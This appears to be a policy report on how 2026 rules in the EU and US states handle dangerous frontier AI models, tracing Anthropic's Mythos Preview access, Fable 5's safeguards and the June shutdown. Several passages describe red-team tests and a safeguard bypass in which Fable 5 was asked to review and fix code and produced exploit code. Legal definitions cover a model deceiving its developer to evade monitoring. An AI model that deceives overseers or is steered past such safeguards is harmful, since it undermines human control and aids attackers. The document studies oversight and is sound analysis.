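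Under the Code's most relevant provision on withdrawal, developers that sign promise to keep offering a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they will restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". This goes further than Anthropic's own policy, which does not require anyone to withdraw a public model. However, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to some conditions. For example, it must normally define measurable levels of capability for each risk and allow a margin for dangers its tests may have missed. It must also explain the process, if any, by which governments influence its decision to keep a model available.

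The Code also covers outside testers, who may discover a danger before the developer does. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable public models and to versions with fewer safeguards, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. A developer can delay publication of the findings for up to 30 business days, or longer if publishing them would materially increase the risk. This gives the developer time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but the Code does not require the developer to send the findings to the AI Office in the meantime.

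### Three American reporting laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was the US government's first rule specifically for models of this size. It was also a reporting rule, and it applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states have kept its threshold, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes for Illinois.

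California first considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in the means to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The state then passed SB 53, a law based on transparency, which took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, take the same approach and come into force on 1 January 2027. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became available again.

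Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which the New York and Illinois texts define in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

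A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack on a hospital therefore seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal directs the model through it step by step, however much damage it does. The June shutdown was about a model's ability to help people hack, the kind of misuse these definitions cover least well.

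According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of New York's law also counted critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model as safety incidents. A serious jailbreak might have qualified. The legislature replaced that definition before the law took effect, bringing New York closer to California. The change gave developers who operate across the country consistent definitions, but it removed a possible early warning for New York.

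In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. The law's reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, allows the office to review reports and pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but not to order a restriction or withdrawal. A large developer that breaks the law risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

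New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can pass the information on. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and the report goes to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

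Neither New York's act nor the reporting and registration rules in Illinois let the state order a withdrawal. New York does forbid developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

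New York can indirectly enforce a company's promise to withdraw a model. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they respond to critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to follow its framework, or up to $3 million if it has broken the law before. If a developer promised in its framework to take a model offline within a day of a certain finding, missing that deadline could be illegal. A developer can avoid this risk by promising less, and the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI contain no such deadline.

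### The deadlines side by side

| Rule | What the developer must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | Same | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | Same | 15 days |
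| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

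New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than the Code's ten days for a death, but the Code covers many more events. A single death involving a model is reportable in Europe, while in New York it must also meet the definition of a critical safety incident, for instance because the developer had lost control of the model. Officials have no deadline for reading a report or deciding how to respond.

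### The first day of a capability surprise

Suppose all these laws were already in force during the hypothetical router attack, in which a researcher finds the dangerous prompt on Monday morning and the developer hears of it at 15:00 on Tuesday.

No one would have to report the discovery. Nobody has been harmed, so the Code would treat it as a near miss at most, and it would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states. If the developer had signed the Code, it would have to judge whether the risk was still acceptable and act accordingly. The authorities would learn of the danger only if someone chose to tell them, for instance if the researcher used the complaint form that the AI Office opened in August 2026.

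If she did so on Monday morning, the Commission would be the only one of these authorities with the legal power to stop the model. It could request a withdrawal or, if it saw an apparent infringement, order interim measures the same day. But its staff would have to reproduce a hacking technique within hours or trust a stranger's account of it, and then defend the decision in court. They would more likely spend the first day phoning the developer and drafting a request for information.

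Now suppose the model had carried out an attack without meaningful human oversight and caused $2 billion in damage, and the developer learned of this at 15:00 on Tuesday. The developer would have to report to New York and Illinois by Friday afternoon and to California by the Wednesday of the week after next. Under the Code, it would have to report to the AI Office by Sunday, or by Thursday if the attack had irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. In the original timetable, the developer's slowest cloud partner had restored the model a full week before California's deadline.

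A pathogen would be a harder case for the American laws. If the developer discovered that a user had designed one with the model's help but had not yet released it, there would be no critical safety incident, because no harm would have resulted. The 24-hour rule covers only such incidents, so it would not apply either. The developer would almost certainly call the police anyway. In New York, every large developer must name three people in its disclosure statement to answer official inquiries about the act. An official who heard of the plot could call one of them and ask the developer to switch the model off, but the act would not require it to agree.

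## April to 9 June 2026: a model held back, then released with safeguards

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, the company released a newer model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards designed to block the use of those skills. Between the two dates, US officials gained considerable influence over who could use Mythos Preview, mostly through private conversations.

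### The decision to hold back Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic described three:

- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
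- FFmpeg, which countless programs use to handle video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing anything.
- In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model linked several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

Maintainers had already patched these three, so Anthropic could discuss them openly. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed since April. This kept the flaws from attackers, but outsiders had to take most of the "thousands" on trust for the time being. By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 organisations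 using the model had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

Anthropic held the model back because of its capability alone, without waiting for a bypass or for harm. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic attributed the decision to how much more capable the model was than its predecessor. It also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. That fits the policy, which has no threshold for hacking. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer presumably made the decision, and they could have decided the other way.

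Anthropic also had discretion over when its own rules applied. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, argues that the company broke its policy by giving its first partners the model weeks before publishing the risk discussion required for a public deployment. Anthropic apparently did not count that early access as public deployment. The critic replies that the policy never defines the term, and that these partners' software runs much of the internet, so a mishap there could have spread very widely.

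### How the access list grew

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It offered participants up to $100 million in free usage and planned to charge them after that, so it could still earn some revenue from the model while holding it back.

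The announcement named 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did so in consultation with US security agencies, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. On 3 March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Mythos Preview gave both sides a reason to talk. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that a meeting about the model was planned for 17 April. Other meetings followed, and both sides described them as productive, according to Politico's *Inside What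 Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

By the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives the official reasons as security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The objection seems to have had some effect, since Anthropic did not announce a large expansion until 2 June.

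That day Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It had worked on the expansion for several weeks with the US government and others. Anonymous officials later gave the Washington Post a less favourable account, which other outlets summarised. They said Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration had approved it. The company then told officials that it had added about 50 more. The two groups total about 160, so they are probably the expansion that Anthropic announced.

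The summaries stress different grievances. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* says the additional organisations already had access when Anthropic disclosed them. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* adds that Anthropic took several days to hand over the names, and that the administration began to consider export controls during the delay. Both rely on the same Post report, so they do not confirm each other. Gizmodo also points out that Jeff Bezos owns the Post and is executive chairman of Amazon, whose researchers' findings about Fable 5 set off the shutdown in June.

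No published rule required Anthropic to have the list approved. Officials had in effect been exercising an unwritten right to decide, and the two sides could easily have understood its scope differently. Anthropic may have seen the 111 names as a courtesy, while officials saw them as a limit. The dispute had serious consequences either way. Herrera and Nolan cite the Post as reporting that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

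### The telecommunications company

The White House asked Anthropic to cut off one of the additional organisations, a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, identifies the company as SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, and reports that Anthropic complied immediately. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that it had acted "quickly". Neither account gives the number of hours it took.

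The date is also uncertain. Fortune's source, speaking in mid-June, said the request came "several weeks ago", but Wired placed it shortly after the expansion in early June. SK Telecom announced on 4 June that it had joined Project Glasswing, Digital Today reported. The company is unlikely to have announced access it had already lost, so the cut-off probably came between 4 June and the export-control order of 12 June.

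Accounts also differ on whether the White House threatened export controls. The White House told Axios that it had done so after learning that the recipient had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party (*They screwed us*, 2026). In the same article, a source close to Anthropic said that the company had revoked access without any such threat, and Wired's account matches the source's.

SK Telecom denied the suspicion, saying "there is no basis for considering our company to be linked with China", according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. In 2024 it earned only about $1.9 million in China and employed seven people there. But it still has a small investment in a joint venture it set up with the state-owned operator China Unicom in 2004, and it held about 6.6 per cent of China Unicom itself until 2009.

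Tom's Hardware suggests that the real concern was the parent company, SK Group, whose other businesses have large interests in China. But SK hynix, the group's memory-chip maker, received Mythos access in the same expansion, so that concern doesn't easily explain why SK Telecom was the one to lose access. Officials may have had intelligence they did not publish.

Restricting access to Mythos Preview was technically easy because Anthropic knew which organisations had it and could remove one without affecting the rest. Anthropic had no such list of Fable 5's users and could not check their nationality.

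### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic announced the expansion, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump said at the time that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, as Axios recounts in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

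The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework for new models. It was to work as follows:

1. *Classification.* The government develops a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while its model is still in development.
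2. *Early access.* The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. *Selection of partners.* The developer and the government together choose who else gets the model early, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to selected partners, which may come well before the general release. For a programme like Project Glasswing, officials would therefore see a model before the outside companies did, and would help choose those companies. The arguments over the access list would have gone through an agreed procedure, although the order does not specify who decides if the two sides disagree about a company.

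Under a separate provision, the Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, for the flaws that such models uncover. Participation was also voluntary. The clearinghouse would coordinate organisations' searches for flaws so that they did not interfere with each other, verify reported flaws, and decide which to repair first. Project Glasswing had shown the need for this. Models could now find flaws so quickly that, by June, Anthropic considered checking, reporting and repairing them to be the main bottleneck.

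Nothing in the order's section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) credits David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, with securing this clause. It prevents officials from reading a licensing power into that section, but another clause preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports. Ten days later, the department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to two models.

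The order deals only with hacking and with what happens before a model is released. It has no procedure for a model that turns out to be dangerous after release.

### The launch on 9 June

In its post of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would require safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". A week later it released Fable 5 and declared its new safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The company did not explain the change. The work may have been almost finished on 2 June. Anthropic may also have lowered its standard. It had called for safeguards that were both strong and precise in the earlier post, but admitted in the launch announcement that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal.

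Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes different safeguards for the two versions. In Fable 5, classifiers screen for requests about hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, and users are notified. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Mythos 5 has the hacking safeguards lifted. Anthropic released it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and planned to add more organisations in consultation with the US government.

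Before the launch, several groups had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards:

- Participants in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.
- An external partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them disguised with one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them.
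- Other outside testers found no universal jailbreak for long hacking tasks, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

These results support only a limited claim. The external partner's test used single messages, while a real attacker can spread a request over a long conversation and invent new techniques. A thousand hours of testing is also little compared with what the public can do in the first days after a launch. The British result was the most worrying, because a skilled team had made partial progress in a short time. Anthropic published it and released the model anyway, arguing that it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It hoped to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it could catch attackers before they used one widely. To help catch them, it began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30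 days, including traffic through cloud companies. Anthropic did not specify in the announcement what discovery would lead it to take Fable 5 offline.

The US government knew about Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic had a pre-release testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and Politico reported that the administration had reviewed the model. Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release. According to Axios, Anthropic claims it received explicit approval. A person close to the company told Politico only that the government had raised no objection in several conversations. An administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

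All of this could be true, since officials may have accepted a small risk of a jailbreak and then reacted differently to an actual one. The later dispute would have been much easier to settle with a written approval that named the tests, the remaining risks and the findings that would reopen the decision. Officials also accused Anthropic of failing to "honor" the executive order, but the framework was voluntary, and officials still had more than seven weeks to finish designing it when Fable 5 came out.

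On 10 June, the day after the launch, Amodei published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes his warning that governments would have to activate "a slow and rickety policy apparatus" to handle risks that were growing surprisingly quickly.

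Mandatory tests matter most if someone can act on a bad result. On 12 June, Anthropic restated what it described as its existing public position, that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments". It wanted Congress to pass a law creating that power, with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. By then, Amazon had told the government about a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the Commerce Department had acted under existing law.

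## 11 and 12 June 2026: the shutdown hour by hour

Fable 5 was on general release for a little over three days. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials that his researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. By about 10 p.m. the next day, Anthropic had taken it offline. Most accounts of the hours in between come from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic, who contradict each other on several points. Times are US Eastern.

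### How the warning reached the government

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a cloud partner. After the launch on 9 June, Amazon researchers broke Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described their method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The model found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that Amazon's report showed bugs in at least four programs but was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

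Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, but they don't give the time, so the interval from discovery to report is unknown. It was probably short, since Fable 5 had been out for only two days when Jassy spoke to the government.

It is also unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. According to Fortune, a source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. If officials did ask for feedback, Jassy was responding to their request. Some Amazon employees nevertheless joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic.

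According to two sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy mentioned the bypass to White House officials on Thursday, during a call they had already scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy spoke to him the same day. Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) instead describes Bessent as the first official to hear of the problem. Bessent had led the government's response to Mythos because of the danger hackers posed to banks, but the Commerce Department is responsible for export controls.

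Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. GeekWire, citing Axios, counts Amazon as one of the five. Neither outlet names the other companies or says whether they had tested Fable 5 themselves. If they had only heard about Amazon's findings, their calls added urgency but no new evidence.

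Bessent then held an emergency meeting with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Digital Today's summary of a Politico report. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, joined the effort to persuade Anthropic. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which also draws on Politico, names four more people who took part in some of the discussions:

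- Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that administers export controls
- Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary
- Richard Walters, a deputy chief of staff
- Walker Barrett, a policy aide

These accounts do not explain how Lutnick or these four learned of the bypass. Colleagues presumably told them. A US official told Axios that Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction, so Trump was involved by Friday.

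### The calls with Anthropic

According to Digital Today's summary, officials took about an hour and a quarter to reach Amodei by phone, and three calls followed. Herrera and Nolan date the government's first contact with Anthropic to Friday, as do Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) and the official who told Axios that the two sides had talked "for hours early Friday".

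NDTV, however, describes a roughly 24-hour effort to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, so the effort must have begun late Thursday afternoon. If officials first contacted Anthropic on Friday, the 24 hours include time they spent conferring among themselves. Digital Today's wording could even mean that the government gave Anthropic 24 hours to take the models down. The accounts from Anthropic's side mention only a much shorter deadline.

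An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat". By that account, the deadline was 2:30 p.m. The source said the caller gave no further details of the threat. Another account from Anthropic's side, published in Fortune, says the government had not previously told the company of any such threat.

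The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) counts the 90 minutes from the letter instead, which would move the deadline to 6:51 p.m. Axios and Fortune are more likely to be right about the order of events, since they spoke to people involved and published within days, while Spencer Fane was writing five weeks later. Fable 5 was still online after both times, and no account mentions a penalty for missing the deadline.

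Accounts of the day conflict over whether Anthropic refused to act. A senior White House official called export controls a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, the adviser who had helped shape the June executive order, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Politico reported that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

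Both sides agree that Amodei argued the bypass was narrow. Anthropic also told officials that the method was relatively simple and that other models could produce the same results. Officials who had already concluded that Fable 5 was dangerous could easily have taken these arguments for a refusal. Amodei may have thought he was still discussing whether there was anything to fix.

The accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had a choice. Sacks, Herrera and Nolan describe a demand to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's source told Axios only about a demand to take the models down. In practice, 90 minutes would not have been enough for a proper repair, and Anthropic did not announce the improved classifier that blocked Amazon's technique until 30 June.

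Amodei could instead have paused Fable 5 for the weekend while engineers from both sides examined the evidence. Anthropic's policy allowed its executives to do this, and they could have done it without conceding that the bypass was serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the model or pause access. That is easy to say in hindsight, but a voluntary pause would at least have let Anthropic decide when to restore service. After the order, it needed the government's consent.

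Anthropic's complaint that it received no details was only partly accurate. Amazon had already told it about the bypass, and Anthropic described the technique publicly that evening. But it did not know why the government considered this particular bypass a threat to national security.

### The letter

According to the US official, Lutnick called Amodei on Friday to tell him that the problem needed a quick solution and that a letter imposing export controls was on its way. Lutnick signed the letter as Commerce Secretary, and Anthropic recorded receiving it at 5:21 p.m. Axios reported that it came from the White House at about 5:30, while Herrera and Nolan wrote that it arrived just after 5.

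He used an is-informed letter, which lets BIS privately notify one company that it now needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic would need a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including to foreigners on its own staff. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the underlying power over emerging technologies. Lawyers doubt that this power extends to hosted models.

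Officials had spent the day talking to Anthropic about a jailbreak, but the reason Lutnick gave in the letter was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military uses he had in mind.

A third explanation appeared the next day, when Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the government had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it had got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

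This suspicion would fit the letter better than a jailbreak does, and the recent dispute over SK Telecom makes it plausible that officials had China in mind. But Albergotti's report relies on one anonymous source. If the suspicion drove the decision, Amodei was arguing about the wrong problem all Friday, because a better classifier in Fable 5 would not stop an intruder who was already using Mythos.

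BIS could act quickly partly because it used an is-informed letter. Officials at the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to issue such a letter. Kessler told a House committee in July that there was no interagency review in this case and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

He also said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on Jassy's warning: "It wasn't based on a phone call." When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The official who spoke to Axios also said that the government had run its own tests once the need to act became apparent. Neither said when the tests took place or what the results were. If testers started only after Jassy's warning and finished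 before the letter, they had about a day at most. That might have been enough time to reproduce Amazon's result, but they would have struggled to establish how much it would help an attacker.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order covered only foreign nationals, but many of them live in the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's home country, even if both people work in the same San Francisco office. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes lawful residents as well as citizens, but includes organisations not incorporated in the United States. A French engineer with a green card could therefore have kept using Fable 5, while a French colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

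Anthropic could not tell these two apart. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, and a payment card shows where the user banks, but neither shows immigration status. Many people also used Fable 5 through other companies' products, whose software sent the requests, so Anthropic had little idea who those people were. To keep the model available to Americans, it would have had to collect and verify documents from a vast number of users and persuade its business customers to do the same.

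Few companies had needed to check the nationality of a chatbot's users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for the law firm's clients, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls to do so.

Although Anthropic had chosen every organisation that could use Mythos 5, it could not tell from a list of organisations which of their employees were foreign. An American bank or software company may have thousands of them. Kahn (2026) reported that night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that the order also applied to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, many of whom needed the models for their work.

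Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the order, so cutting off everyone was the safest way for Anthropic to comply.

Lutnick may have wanted the full shutdown. According to the US official, Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The only source for this is one unnamed official speaking three weeks later, but it is consistent with officials' requests on Friday that Anthropic withdraw the model entirely. The export-control law they used applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not identify who was foreign, so it shut the models down for everyone.

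If Anthropic had been able to check its users, applying the order literally would have done little to stop the jailbreak, because the same prompts would still have worked for an American criminal or for a foreign spy using an American's account.

### From the letter to the last connection

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, recorded the clearest evidence of when access ended. At 9:01 p.m. he noted that Fable 5 still worked for him in Anthropic's app and its coding tool. He then ran a short program that sent it "hi" about once a minute. Attempt 36 received a reply at 9:57:59 p.m. Attempt 37 failed at 9:59:00 p.m., with a message that Fable 5 was unavailable and that he should use Opus 4.8. His log places the cut-off within about a minute, but only for one user on one channel. Axios and Fortune both put the cut-off at about 10 p.m.

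| Time (Eastern) | Event | Interval from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | Amazon warns the administration, according to Axios | Roughly 17 to 24 hours before |
| Friday 1:00 p.m. | The government sets the 90-minute deadline, according to Anthropic's side | 4 h 21 min before |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline expires | 2 h 51 min before |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the letter | – |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page, as preserved by IsDown | 3 h 29 min after |
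| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access, as preserved by Pingoru | 4 h 5 min after |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's program loses access | 4 h 38 min after |
| 11:04 p.m. | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min after |
| Saturday 4:25 a.m. | Netlify announces that requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 h 4 min after |

The government took most of a day to issue an order after Amazon's warning, and Anthropic took about another four and a half hours to carry it out on its own service. Almost nine hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and Willison's last attempt. That was slow if officials believed attackers could exploit the bypass at any moment, but very fast for a government with no procedure for withdrawing an AI model.

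It is unclear why the shutdown took so long after the letter. Anthropic may have spent part of the evening trying to reverse the decision, since Amodei and colleagues spoke to the administration again after learning of the controls. Engineers also had to close access through several apps, the API and the cloud companies. Willison could still use the model 69 minutes after Anthropic announced its suspension, so anyone hoping to misuse Fable 5 had over an hour's warning before losing access.

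The last two entries in the table are from companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, moved customers' automated assistants to Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026). Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) places Netlify, which hosts websites, later still, but Netlify's customers may have been getting errors for hours by then.

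IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status history also lists a rise in errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m., four minutes after Willison lost access. A sudden influx of Fable 5 users to the older model could have caused this, although Opus 4.8 had similar trouble earlier that week.

### Deciding by phone

On Friday afternoon, neither side had a written government finding on how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic said that evening that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order. After hours of argument, the company apparently still wasn't sure which document the government was relying on. A one-page finding would have helped if it had named the technique, described what it made possible and explained why other tools could not do the same.

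The two sides also had no test whose result both would accept. Their main factual disagreement was whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything that other models did not. Testers could have begun to settle this by giving the same code and prompts to several models while both sides watched. Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but officials had little reason to trust its result. Even with a shared result, the two sides would still have had to decide how serious a bypass must be before a model is withdrawn, and Anthropic later acknowledged that neither developers nor governments had an agreed standard.

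Anthropic sought an outside opinion from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security. After seeing Amazon's report, she told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She said the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders would ask. But Anthropic had chosen her, and according to Axios, the administration considered a cybersecurity expert enlisted by the company to be a "radical Democrat". There was no independent expert body with the standing to advise both sides, like the safety board that does so when a drug trial runs into trouble.

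It was also unclear who in government should receive the warning. Jassy raised it on a call about another subject, and White House officials sent him to the Treasury, but the order eventually came from the Commerce Department. At least four other companies called whichever senior officials they could reach. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) helps explain this. Sacks was stepping back from daily work on AI, and another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was preparing to leave. Their influence was passing to a larger group of officials.

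Just Security criticised the government for being willing to shut down a public model without a binding framework or a clear process. If the government really needed more than an hour to reach Anthropic's chief executive by phone, the company wasn't fully prepared either. An emergency plan like the one O'Brien and colleagues proposed would have named someone else to take the call.

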